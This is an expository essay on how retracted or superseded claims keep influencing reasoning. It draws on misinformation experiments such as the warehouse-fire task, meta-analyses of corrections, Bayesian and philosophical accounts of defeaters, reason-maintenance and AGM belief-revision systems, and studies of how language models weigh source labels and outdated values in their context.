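Early chatbots gave more weight to claims that looked authoritative. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, Vicuna and Alpaca with false statements, such as that water is highly toxic, written as tweets, blog posts, news reports or research papers. All three models answered fewer questions correctly with each step from tweet to research paper. These models are now obsolete. The experiment changed the wording along with the apparent source, so the research papers may have had more influence partly because they gave more detailed support.

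In newer work, the apparent source of a claim still affects how much models rely on it. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) compared 27 models and found that most relied more on a document's claims than on a user's. The later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, strengthened this preference. Most models were also poor at telling helpful outside information from harmful.

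Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, varied the labelled source of a wrong step without changing its wording. They inserted the step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept 30 problems on which the model did not correct it unprompted. They then asked the model to check its work, in some conditions after repeating the step as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry from memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to point out the error, and the best label in each raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

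Repeating the error draws attention to it, which explains only part of the result. Qwen2.5-72B pointed out 17 percent of the arithmetic errors when they appeared only in its own reasoning. Repeating them there raised the rate by about 7 points. Putting the repeated error in a wrapper with no role raised it to 40 percent, and labelling it as memory raised it to 70 percent. The final answers hardly improved, because the models had often worked out the right result without mentioning the error. Models that already caught most errors had little room to improve, and DeepSeek-R1 caught all of them under every label.

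An agent might examine its own mistake more critically when the mistake comes back as a saved note, but this depends on what the developer tells it about its memory. In a test on problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, the model adopted a wrong claim about 83 percent of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but only 3.3 percent of the time when the claim appeared as memory. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat its memory as true and not to verify it raised the rate for memory to 70 percent.

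## How the continued influence of a retracted claim is measured

Psychologists usually measure continued influence by asking people to explain an event rather than asking whether they believe the retracted claim. People asked whether the closet held paint can simply repeat the correction. To explain why the fire was so intense, they have to rely on their own understanding of what happened, and they may mention the paint. Much of this research uses a design that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published in 1988 and Johnson and Seifert developed further in the 1990s.

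### The warehouse task

In Johnson and Seifert's 1992 version, 64 students read a booklet of 13 short messages about the fire, one to a page. The claim about the paint and gas cylinders was in message 5. Some students read the police investigator's correction in message 6, and others read it in message 12. A control group read in message 5 that the closet was empty, and never read about any paint.

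The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts in the messages. Ten more required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The last two checked whether the students had noticed a correction or contradiction. The factual questions came first so that the inference questions could not bias the answers to them.

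The researchers counted every mention of the paint or gas cylinders unless the student also dismissed it as false. They also counted answers consistent with careless storage, even if they did not mention paint.

| Group | Mentions of paint or gas | Answers fitting careless storage | Recalled the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never told | 1.0 | 1.3 | – |
| Corrected immediately | 3.5 | 4.0 | 90.9% |
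| Corrected in message 12 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 100% |

The pattern was the same when the researchers left out the few students who had not recalled the correction, so forgetting it does not explain these numbers.

The two correction groups tested whether people keep relying on the paint because they draw conclusions from it while they still believe in it, and later fail to find and revise them all. Students who read the correction immediately had almost no time to draw such conclusions, and the messages had not yet described the features of the fire that paint would explain. Yet they relied on the paint as much as students who read the correction later. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, reported the same result in two experiments. Some students had apparently used the paint to explain the fire after reading that there was none.

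On the retrieval-failure account, these students did not recall the correction when they answered. On the model-updating account, they kept the paint in their mental model of the fire, perhaps because nothing else in the story explained the fumes and explosions.

### Why the task needs three groups

Suppose that researchers give each answer a score of 1 if it relies on the paint and 0 if it does not. In an invented experiment, people who never heard about the paint average 0.10, people who heard about it and got no correction average 0.70, and people who heard both the claim and its retraction average 0.35. Two figures summarize the result:

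Share of the claim's effect removed = (0.70 − 0.35) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.35 / 0.60 = 58%

Influence remaining = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25

Without the never-told group, the researchers would conclude that the retraction had halved reliance on the paint. They might also treat the whole 0.35 as continued influence, although people would have scored 0.10 without hearing the claim. Without the uncorrected group, they would find the remaining 0.25 but not know whether the retraction had removed most of the claim's effect or hardly any. Johnson and Seifert's 1992 experiment had no uncorrected group. The corrected students mentioned the paint and gas between 1.7 and 2.5 times more than the control group, which shows that some influence survived, but we can't tell from these data how much the correction had reduced it.

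The percentage removed is unreliable when the claim had little effect to begin with. If the uncorrected group had averaged 0.15 instead of 0.70, a change of 0.02 in the corrected group's score would move this figure by 40 percentage points. Researchers should therefore always report the remaining influence alongside the percentage.

A researcher can test the same language model in all three conditions by using separate conversations, but a person who has heard about the paint cannot then be tested as someone who has not.

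### What the questions add to the score

Johnson and Seifert's students answered in their own words. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, compared this format with a closed one in four online experiments. They used a 15-message version of the story, with the claim in message 6 and the correction in message 13. For the open questions, coders gave a typed answer a point only if it stated or strongly implied that the paint or gas had contributed to the fire. General remarks about flammable things in the building scored no points, because paper is flammable too. For the closed questions, people divided ten points among four explanations. When the question was about the explosions, the options were gas cylinders, drums of liquid accelerant, chemicals in photocopiers, and cooking equipment.

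In the first two experiments, the correction significantly reduced reliance on the paint only with open questions. In the next two, which had about twice as many people, it did so only with closed questions. The format probably did not cause this reversal. Connor Desai and Reimers think that a plain correction has only a small effect on typed answers to this story, so experiments of the usual size will sometimes miss it. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) presented the fire as a series of tweets to 365 people, who typed their answers. The corrected groups did mention the paint and gas less than the uncorrected group.

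Closed questions are quicker, nobody has to code the answers by hand, and fewer people abandon the study. But the list of options puts the retracted claim in front of people again just as they answer, and it offers them alternatives they might not have thought of. It also changes what a score means. In a French replication of Johnson and Seifert's work, *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) gave 44 people six closed questions, with 60 points to distribute in total. People who had never heard about the paint still gave 15.8 points to explanations based on it, close to the 15 that someone with no opinion would give by spreading the points evenly over four options. Participants who received the correction gave 21.7 points, so only about six of those points reflect continued influence.

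The difference between the groups was *d* = 0.69, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. In Johnson and Seifert's experiment, *d* was 1.52. The replication was small, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.29, so it is much better evidence for the existence of the effect than for its size.

The results of the check on memory for the retraction also depend on how the question is worded. In one of Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiments, 95 percent of the people who read a plain correction could report it. In Connor Desai and Reimers's online experiments, only a little over half could. The researchers suspect that many people remembered the correction but did not realize that the question was about it. Some online participants may also have missed the retraction altogether, which matters because the task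 is meant to detect people who took it in and still used the claim. In the first closed-question experiment, when asked what the closet had contained before the fire, only 23 percent of the people who had read a plain correction chose the right answer, that it was empty.

Even the comparison with a never-told group can be hard to interpret. In their last two experiments, Connor Desai and Reimers replaced that group with people who first read about the paint in the correction, which said that a closet reported to contain paint had been empty. These people relied on the paint about as much as people who had read the claim first and the correction later. Connor Desai and Reimers take this as a sign that people recall the paint without the context in which they read about it. Laurent and colleagues object that the result would look the same if the correction had worked completely and both groups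 were mentioning paint spontaneously. So many spontaneous mentions seem unlikely when answers are typed and strictly scored, but the objection is harder to dismiss for closed questions that list paint as an option. A fourth group that never saw the word "paint" in the story would have settled the question.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Meta-analyses*, which combine the results of many experiments, consistently find that corrections reduce the influence of a false claim but usually don't eliminate it. Their estimates of how much influence remains vary widely. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated three separate effects: how far a false claim moves people, how far a correction moves them back, and how much influence remains. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) measured how close corrected people came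 to people without the false belief. An earlier meta-analysis, *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), focused on how much corrections change belief. The two Walter meta-analyses report correlations (*r*), which the table also converts to approximate values of *d*.

| Meta-analysis | Effect of the claim | Effect of the correction | Influence remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | d = 2.41 to 3.08 | d = 1.14 to 1.33 | d = 0.75 to 1.06 |
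| Walter and Murphy | – | r = .35 (d about 0.75) | – |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | – | – | r = −.05 (d about 0.1) |

The estimates of remaining influence differ by a factor of seven or more, although the two meta-analyses covered similar numbers of people (6,878 and 6,527). This is most likely because they pooled different experiments, and the material used in this field varies widely. According to a press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017), Chan and colleagues included both an invented traffic accident and the real, politically charged rumor that the 2010 US health reform would create "death panels". Walter and Murphy found that corrections worked much better on claims that researchers had made up for an experiment (r = .48) than on false claims already in circulation (r = .14). The average depends heavily on the proportion of each kind, so neither estimate is a good prediction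 for a particular retraction.

The meta-analyses are more useful for identifying the conditions under which false claims persist. Chan and colleagues found that false claims persisted more strongly when people had thought of reasons to support them. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's worldview and come from the source of the original claim. They work less well when that source was credible, when people heard the claim several times, or when time passed before the correction. Johnson and Seifert found no benefit from correcting immediately, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about time, because their delay lasted only as long as it takes to read a few short messages.

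A recent dispute shows how merging the two figures from the invented example can hide a retraction's effect. In 2023 Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections to false claims about science, which reported in its abstract that debunking was, on average, unsuccessful (d = 0.11, not significantly different from zero). They had counted the effect that corrections removed as positive and the effect that remained as negative, then averaged the two. By this method, the retraction in the invented example would score only (0.35 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.05, even though it removed more than half of the claim's effect.

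Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objects to averaging the effect of corrections with the effect of claims that persist after correction. He compares it to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five more he wanted to lose, and concluding that the diet had failed. When he analyzed the two kinds of result separately, corrections had a clear effect (d = 0.48) and so did the persisting claims (d = −0.39). He warns against quoting even these averages, because the underlying studies are so different. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection to the pooling in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

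Chan and Albarracín (2025) reply to Butler and colleagues that they never meant zero to indicate a useless correction. On their measure, zero means that the correction removed as much influence as persisted. They also had a practical reason for combining the results, since only 28 percent of the experiments measured both effects and the rest lacked one of the necessary comparisons. Their reply fairly describes what the measure can do, but it does not support the wording of the abstract. Their separate estimate for corrections is d = 0.39.

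The reply also raises a problem for every estimate in this area. Published work on corrections seems to be missing studies in which corrections failed, and published work on persistence seems to be missing studies in which little influence persisted. If researchers tend to publish only the effect they were looking for, corrections will look more powerful, and false claims more persistent, than they are.

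### When the claim is about a person

Retractions seem to work much better when the false claim concerns a stranger's character. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about a man named John, supposedly from people who knew him. Most were neutral, such as "John likes to sing in the car." One described bad behavior, which differed between experiments, and another made that behavior more plausible. For example, people who read that John had an affair with his best friend's wife also read that he and his own wife had seen a marriage therapist. For one group, a later statement headed "RETRACTION" denied the bad behavior. A second group read no denial, and a control group read a harmless statement instead of the bad one.

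People then rated how likable John was from 1 to 7 and answered seven inference questions, which together gave a score from 0 to 7. The table compares each of the two groups that read the bad statement with the control group.

| What John supposedly did | Likability lost, no retraction | Likability lost, retraction | Added inference score, no retraction | Added inference score, retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
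| Had an affair | 0.74 | 0.15 | 3.69 | 0.23 |
| Kicked his dog in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 | 4.22 | 0.49 |
| Cut down his neighbors' tree | 0.69 | −0.08 | 3.74 | 0.02 |

Only the dog experiment found a statistically significant continued influence effect, on both measures. However, the retraction removed about 80 percent of the damage to John's likability in both the dog and the affair experiments. The claim about kicking the dog had done twice as much damage as the claim about the affair, so the damage that remained was also twice as large, which was enough to detect. After the retraction about the tree, no effect remained on either measure.

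The other two experiments do not prove that the effect was absent, because Mickelberg and colleagues could not establish that any remaining influence was small enough to ignore. Combining all three experiments gave no significant effect on either measure. These results are consistent with a small effect that appears in only some studies, or with an effect that occurs only with certain claims.

The researchers had found no continued influence in four earlier experiments in which people rated John repeatedly as they read. They suspected that the repeated ratings had drawn attention to the latest information, including the retraction. Asking for ratings only at the end, as in the warehouse task, did not reliably produce the effect. The conspicuous heading on the retraction may have helped people notice it. In unpublished work, Connor Desai and Reimers found that labelling the warehouse correction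 as a correction made people much more likely to report it afterwards.

Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that events and people differ in how much they need explaining. Retracting the claim about the paint leaves the fire without a cause, whereas retracting the claim that John had an affair leaves nothing about him unexplained. Retracted claims have continued to influence impressions of people when the claims matched something participants may already have believed about a group. In one study, a false claim that a politician had accepted donations from a convicted felon continued to harm impressions of him after it was corrected, but only among supporters of the opposing party. In another, a retracted psychiatric diagnosis continued to affect how people judged a patient.

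## What a reasoner should do when evidence is withdrawn

Experiments on continued influence usually count it as an error if people rely on a retracted claim more than a group that was never told it. That is fair only if the retraction should have brought their reliance down to that group's level, which depends on what it said and how much reason people had to believe the retraction.

### Denying a claim or removing its basis

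In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock uses the word *defeater* for information that can force someone to give up a conclusion, and distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Someone who has seen only white swans may conclude that all swans are white, and a black swan rebuts that conclusion. An *undercutting defeater* breaks the connection between the evidence and the conclusion without giving any reason to think the conclusion is false. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom you consider very reliable, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert could still be right by accident, but his word no longer gives you a reason to believe his claim.

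The statement that the closet was empty rebuts the claim that it held paint. If the police had instead announced that the officer who reported the paint had never entered the warehouse, they would have undercut the claim, but there might still have been paint in the closet. Some retractions do both, such as the one in Hey and colleagues' chemical-dumping story, which undercuts the accusation by saying there is no evidence for it and rebuts it by saying that the company followed the rules.

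Learning that the closet was empty also removes a premise for concluding that the owner was careless, but it isn't evidence that the owner was careful.

Superseded information involves a different inference. Pollock points out that people constantly assume that things stay as they were. Someone who checks one clock against another assumes that the first has not jumped while they look at the second. "The closet held paint in January, so it holds paint now" relies on the same assumption. News that the owner cleared the closet in March rebuts the conclusion about the present, but the January record is still correct.

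An undercutting defeater may be useless to someone with source amnesia. A person who has forgotten hearing about the swans from Herbert cannot tell that Simon's warning concerns that belief, but a direct denial would still give them reason to doubt it. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon has argued that undercutting defeaters work only together with beliefs about what the original belief was based on, while rebutting defeaters work alone. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this as an account of justification. Whoever is right, an agent whose note reads only "owner careless with storage" has no way to connect that note to a report that has just lost its basis.

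### How far belief should fall

Bayes' theorem specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to apply to *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reasoner updates the odds by multiplying them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of receiving the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false.

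Suppose someone who knows warehouses thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the closet held paint. An officer then reports that it did. If officers are four times as likely to report paint when it is there as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 4.

Odds before the report = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43

Odds after the report = 0.43 × 4 = 1.71

Belief after the report = 1.71 / (1 + 1.71) = 0.63

What should happen next depends on the retraction:

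| What the person learns after the report | Calculation | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally reliable, independent witness denies it | 1.71 × 1/4 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| A witness who is not independent denies it | 1.71 × 1/2 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| An investigator searched the closet and found it empty | 1.71 × 1/20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The report had no basis | 0.43 × 1 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The independent witness might deny there was paint 80 percent of the time when there was none and 20 percent of the time when there was some, which gives a ratio of 20/80, or 1/4. The other witness might be a colleague of the officer who has read the report and is under pressure from the warehouse owner to withdraw it. This colleague might also deny there was paint 80 percent of the time when there was none, but 40 percent of the time when there was some, which gives a ratio of 1/2. A person who still gives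 the paint a probability of 0.46 after the colleague's denial has made no mistake.

A connection between the source of a claim and the source of its denial can strengthen the denial. A newspaper that retracts its own story despite the harm to its reputation has probably found evidence against it, so its denial may deserve more weight than a stranger's.

Unlike the others, the last row changes the evidential value of the original report instead of adding a second report against it. If the officer would have reported paint whatever was in the closet, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should never have changed the person's belief. The person should return to 0.30, and any belief above that is an error.

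People are seldom certain that a report had no basis. Suppose a retraction leaves someone 80 percent sure of this, and that they should believe the report to degree 0.30 if it had no basis and 0.63 if it did. Their belief should then be 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.37. The extra 0.07 would look like continued influence in an experiment, but it reflects reasonable doubt about the retraction.

The never-told level can also be too lenient a standard. After the investigator's search, belief should fall to 0.08, so someone who returned to 0.30 would still give the paint too much weight. Johnson and Seifert's experiment with 64 students avoided this problem because the control group also read that the closet was empty. Both groups ended up with the same information about the closet, so the corrected group's extra mentions of paint are hard to defend unless those readers had some reason to doubt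 the correction.

### Whether people reason this way

Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, argue that continued influence can be rational, for the reason the 0.46 in the table illustrates. Whoever issues a retraction usually knows about the original claim, so the two reports are not independent. The researchers represented this with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and tables of probabilities give the strength of each connection. The variables were whether the claim was true, whether each source was reliable and what each source reported. The first report could influence the second.

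The researchers recruited 101 people online to read four short news stories, including one about a road accident that a police officer blamed on the driver. One group read a claim and a retraction from the same source, another read them from different sources, and a control group read neutral information in place of the claim. Participants also estimated how likely each source was to make a mistaken report if it was reliable and if it was not. The researchers put the average answers into the network, so it used the participants' own assumptions about the sources.

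The network predicted that after the retraction, belief in the claim should stay above its starting level and the sources should lose credibility. Participants did rate the sources as less reliable after the sources contradicted each other or themselves. They also showed the usual continued influence effect, agreeing more than the control group with statements that fitted the retracted claim. But when asked directly how likely the claim was to be true, participants gave estimates below even the starting level, so by the network's standard they lowered their belief too far.

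The two measures moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the claim was influencing people's understanding of the story in a way their stated belief did not capture. This counts against the simple explanation that people show the effect because they sensibly continue to half believe the claim, since their direct estimates should then have stayed high as well.

The comparison with the starting level is less reliable than the comparison between the two measures. The researchers didn't ask participants how likely the claim was before they read the story. Instead, they inferred the starting level from the control group's final estimates, treating this group as having heard one report in favor of the claim, although the paper describes the group as having read neutral information. They also chose the four stories that produced the largest effects in a pilot study of eight stories, so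 we can infer little about retractions in general from the size of the effect.

*The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Connor Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) added an analysis of individuals, again with 101 participants. Many of them accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, but very few carried out the full update that the network required. A group average can match a Bayesian prediction even if hardly anyone in the group reasons that way, for example because some people revise too much and others too little. The two papers show that continued influence can be rational, but they are much weaker evidence that rational updating produces it.

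In another experiment, people came closer to the network's predictions and showed no continued influence. Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, told 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans that one prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe, and then that another prosecutor had cleared him or her. Their network had no arrow between the two prosecutors' statements, so it treated them as independent witnesses. Belief in the bribe rose by about 8 points out of 100 after the accusation and returned to its original level after the correction, whether the politician belonged to the participant's own party, the other party or neither. The participants' final estimates did not differ significantly from the predictions of networks built from each person's own answers.

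The accusation had influenced people so little that not much influence could persist. The researchers also asked for the probability directly at all three stages and never asked people to explain events in the story, the kind of question on which Madsen and colleagues found the effect. Sanna and colleagues themselves caution that someone can update consistently from their own assumptions and still not reason well.

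### Whether people must remember their reasons

The Bayesian examples assume that people remember which evidence changed their beliefs and by how much. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people cannot do this and that a theory of rational belief should not require it. He was arguing against the *foundations theory*, which holds that people should keep a belief only as long as they have an adequate justification for it.

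Feldman (1989), in a review of the book, summarizes the argument that people forget the original justification for most of what they believe, and would have to fill their minds with useless detail to avoid this. The foundations theory therefore implies that they should abandon most of their beliefs, which is absurd. Harman prefers a *coherence theory*, which allows people to keep a belief until they positively believe that their reasons for it were no good, so merely forgetting those reasons is harmless.

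Feldman objects that Harman has left out a third possibility, that a belief can gain a new justification after its holder has forgotten the first. Feldman had forgotten how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody had recently corrected him when he mentioned the governor. This was reason enough to go on believing it. If he found himself believing that next Sunday would be sunny, with no forecast in mind and no record of being right about such things, he would not be justified.

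Harman's coherence theory also excuses less continued influence than it may seem to. In some experiments, people kept a belief after learning that researchers had invented the evidence for it. Harman took this as a sign that people do not keep track of what their beliefs rest on. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) replies that these people had positively learned that their reasons were no good, so the coherence theory requires them to give up the belief. It also requires this of someone who recalls that the closet was empty and still blames the paint. The theory does excuse a reader who decided on Monday that the owner was careless, had forgotten why by Friday, and only then learned that there had been no paint.

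### Keeping the reasons on record

Computer scientists had already built programs that record the reasons for beliefs. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes the *truth maintenance system*, which Doyle published in 1979 and later preferred to call a reason maintenance system. The system stores beliefs separately from the reasons for them. Each reason lists the beliefs that must be present, the beliefs that must be absent, and the belief that then follows. A belief is "in" if a valid chain of reasons supports it and "out" if none does.

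The system stores a report as the reason for believing that the warehouse closet held paint. It stores that belief as a reason for believing that the owner was careless, and the belief about the owner as a reason for believing that the insurer may refuse to pay.

| Reasons on record | Closet held paint | Owner was careless | Insurer may refuse to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of paint | in | in | in |
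| Report withdrawn | out | out | out |
| Report withdrawn, but an inspector found blocked fire exits | out | in | in |

When the report is withdrawn, the system follows the links and drops every belief that depended on it. In the last row, the inspector's finding is an independent reason to think that the owner was careless, so the system drops only the belief about the paint. This procedure mechanically applies the distinction between a retracted claim and withdrawn support.

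The chain of reasons must not be circular. Suppose someone had also entered the owner's carelessness as a reason to believe the paint was there. The two beliefs would then support each other, and a program that checked only whether each belief had some reason would keep both after the report was withdrawn. Doyle's system drops both because it requires every chain to end in something that needs no further support. An agent that writes notes from its own notes could easily create such a circle.

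A program can handle superseded information by listing which beliefs must be absent for another belief to hold. For example, it can store the rule that the closet still holds paint if it held paint in January and nothing shows that anyone has cleared it since. If news arrives that the closet was cleared, the program removes the belief about the present but keeps the January entry. Doyle uses the same device to imitate Harman's theory by giving every belief a standing reason that holds until someone directly challenges it.

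The system works only with what someone has entered. It does not interpret the beliefs it stores, so the larger program has to flag when two of them contradict each other. It also cannot trace a conclusion to a premise if nobody recorded the connection.

### Removing a belief without denying it

A different formal theory works without recorded reasons. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it goes by their initials, *AGM*. It treats a person's beliefs as a set of sentences and describes three ways to change them. *Expansion* adds a sentence. *Contraction* removes one, leaving the person with no opinion on it. *Revision* adds a sentence and removes whatever conflicts with it. Revision combines the other two, as an equation called the *Levi identity* shows:

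K ∗ A = (K ÷ not-A) + A

Here K is the set of beliefs, A is the new sentence, and ∗, ÷ and + stand for revision, contraction and expansion. To accept that the closet was empty, a person first stops believing that it was not empty and then adds the belief that it was. Someone who learns only that the report of paint had no basis, and who has no other reason to believe there was paint, should stop after the contraction and hold no view on the closet's contents. In the Bayesian example, this meant going back to 0.30.

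AGM requires people to give up as little as possible, but this does not settle what to give up. For example, someone who must stop believing that the closet held both paint and gas cylinders could drop either the belief about the paint or the belief about the cylinders. Gärdenfors proposed ordering beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, meaning how reluctant a person is to give up each one, so that the less entrenched belief goes first.

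Gärdenfors used an example about a man called Oscar to show how this ordering can replace recorded reasons. A person believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that he is wearing it. The person then stops believing that it is raining. They should also give up the belief that Oscar is wearing his hat if rain is his only reason to wear one, but keep it if he wears one in any weather. In AGM, the person keeps the belief about the hat if "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat" is more entrenched than "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat", and gives it up otherwise.

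Gärdenfors thought the ordering was enough. He wrote that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and that people seldom have a justification withdrawn. Doyle replies that Gärdenfors never calculated how much work his own method takes. Each new inference can change which beliefs depend on which, so the ordering needs updating as often as a list of reasons would. If the ordering contains all the information in the reasons, keeping it up to date should take about as much work. The ordering also handles beliefs with several independent reasons poorly, although these should survive the loss of a single reason.

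### Whether a machine has the same excuse

Harman's argument rests on the limits of human memory, and Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, points out that computers do not share them. Keeping track of reasons is hard for people but easy to program. When a program deletes a belief, it follows the pointers to the beliefs it supported and deletes those too, unless they have other support. Millgram adds that judging how well a whole set of beliefs hangs together is probably much harder, even for a computer. A coherence theory that required this could be harder to follow than the theory Harman rejected as too hard.

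Updating its beliefs would take an agent little computing time. For the simplest kind of reasons, which require only that certain beliefs be present, Doyle says the time grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs. The agent run that Ameur and colleagues describe contains 3,762 conversation turns and derived memories in total. The cube of that is about 53 billion steps, which would take an ordinary processor roughly a minute, and Doyle says updates usually take much less time. Reasons that also require certain beliefs to be absent can take far longer in the worst case. But Doyle notes that a system that records reasons does not have to use them at every step, so a developer can record the links and follow them only when a correction arrives.

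Millgram also observes that "too hard" is a judgement about what we may reasonably expect of someone. A teacher may excuse a high school senior from a college-level problem and, three months later, expect the same student to solve it as a freshman, although the student's abilities have not changed. Millgram argues that asking which method to use with limited resources makes the most sense when an engineer is designing a device. Developers of an agent's memory are in much the same position as that engineer. They can choose to store the links, and if they omit them to save a little space, they cannot use Harman's argument to excuse the resulting errors.

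Recording the right links is harder than storing them. When a language model writes a conclusion, the log shows which notes were in its context but not which ones it used. Software that linked the conclusion to all of those notes would flag many conclusions that never depended on the retracted note. If the software instead asked the model for its reasons, the model might name the wrong ones. Even a correct link shows only that a conclusion needs checking. Most of the downstream conclusions in Chae and colleagues' experiment were still right, so an agent that deleted every linked conclusion would lose more good conclusions than bad.

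Harman's excuse applies better to a model's weights, because a model that associates warehouse fires with paint has no record of which training data the association came from. Its position is like Feldman's with Governor Cuomo. The model may have good grounds to rely on what it learned if it is usually right about such things, but it cannot check whether someone has since withdrawn the original source.

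## When the old version and the correction compete at recall

A correction helps only if people recall it while reasoning. According to the retrieval-failure account, people store both the original claim and its retraction but often recall only the claim when asked about the event.

The account assumes that people recall the original claim automatically but have to search their memory for the correction. A question about toxic fumes brings paint to mind because the reader has already connected paint with fumes. The report that the closet was empty has no such connection to fumes, so retrieving it takes attention and a reason to search. If this is right, people should rely on a retracted claim more when it feels familiar, when time has weakened their memory of the correction, or when they are distracted.

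The false-fame experiments fit this pattern, since the familiarity of a name outlasted students' memory of where they had read it. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The role of familiarity in correcting inaccurate information*, looked for the same pattern with false claims. People rated how far they believed various statements, learned which were facts and which were myths, and rated them again immediately or later. Over a week, the effect of correcting a myth faded faster than the effect of confirming a fact. Both had made the statement more familiar, which helps people keep believing a fact but works against a correction. But the difference did not appear over three weeks. People over 65, who often have more trouble recollecting details than recognizing what is familiar, were worse at retaining the corrections.

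Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, produced false fame without any delay by giving people a second task while they read the list. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2011), in *Correcting false information in memory*, varied how well people learned a false claim and its retraction, either by repeating them or by distracting people as they read. Stronger retractions reduced the influence of well-learned claims. But poorly learned claims kept some influence even after a strong retraction, which is odd if people recall whichever memory is stronger. Both experiments distracted people while they were reading, so the distraction may have affected what they stored as well as what they could retrieve. Distracting people only while they answer would test retrieval more directly.

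In Johnson and Seifert's study, more than 90 percent of corrected readers could report the correction, yet many had still mentioned paint in earlier answers. These results do not necessarily contradict the account, because reporting the correction when asked about corrections does not show that it came to mind during those earlier answers.

### Many old values in one context

A language model with the whole conversation in its context still has the exact words of the correction, but older statements can compete with it. Psychologists use the term *proactive interference* when earlier information disrupts recall of later information on the same subject. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models for this with a stream of updates to 46 categories, with between 3 and 400 updates per category. The stream might include "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", with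 updates to other categories in between. At the end, the model had to give the latest value in every category.

Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Large models started with perfect accuracy and declined slowly, but by 400 updates all except one of the medium-sized models had fallen to zero. When there were few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. With more updates they came from further back, and with the most updates the models increasingly gave words that had never appeared. Longer values also made the task harder. With 20 updates per category, no model got more than 40 percent right once each value was ten words long.

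More updates also make the text longer, and length alone could cause errors. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by comparing texts of the same length with and without old values for the item being asked about. GPT-4o and models with around 70 billion parameters made mistakes when the text contained 64 old values, but they answered every question correctly when a text with the same number of lines contained none.

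Telling models to forget the old values hardly helped. Late in the stream, Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a category. With 100 updates, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and the wrong answers now clustered around the values just before the instruction. Such instructions seem to work better on people. Wang and Sun cite Festini and Reuter-Lorenz (2014), who found that telling people to forget some items reduced the interference from them.

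A fake exchange in the middle of the stream did help the models. In it, the user asked for the current values, the assistant gave an invented reply, and a new user message introduced the remaining updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. The models apparently treated everything before the exchange as part of a finished task. An agent could rarely use this method, because it would discount old information that is still correct along with the values it should ignore.

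### Why old values win

Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a simplified model that has one layer of attention and copies each value with a probability equal to the attention it receives. If all the old values have the same attention score, the probability of copying the current one is

P(current) = eˢ / (eˢ + k)

Here k is the number of old values, and s is how much higher the current value's score is than theirs. If s is 3, eˢ is about 20, so the current value gets about 20 times as much attention as any single old one.

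| Old values | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the current value | 95% | 83% | 72% | 56% | 39% | 24% | 14% |

The old values outnumber the current one, even though the current value never becomes a worse match for the question. Starting from 4 old values, each doubling of their number produces a drop of 10 to 17 points, similar to the decline Wang and Sun measured. A real model has many layers and may not behave this simply.

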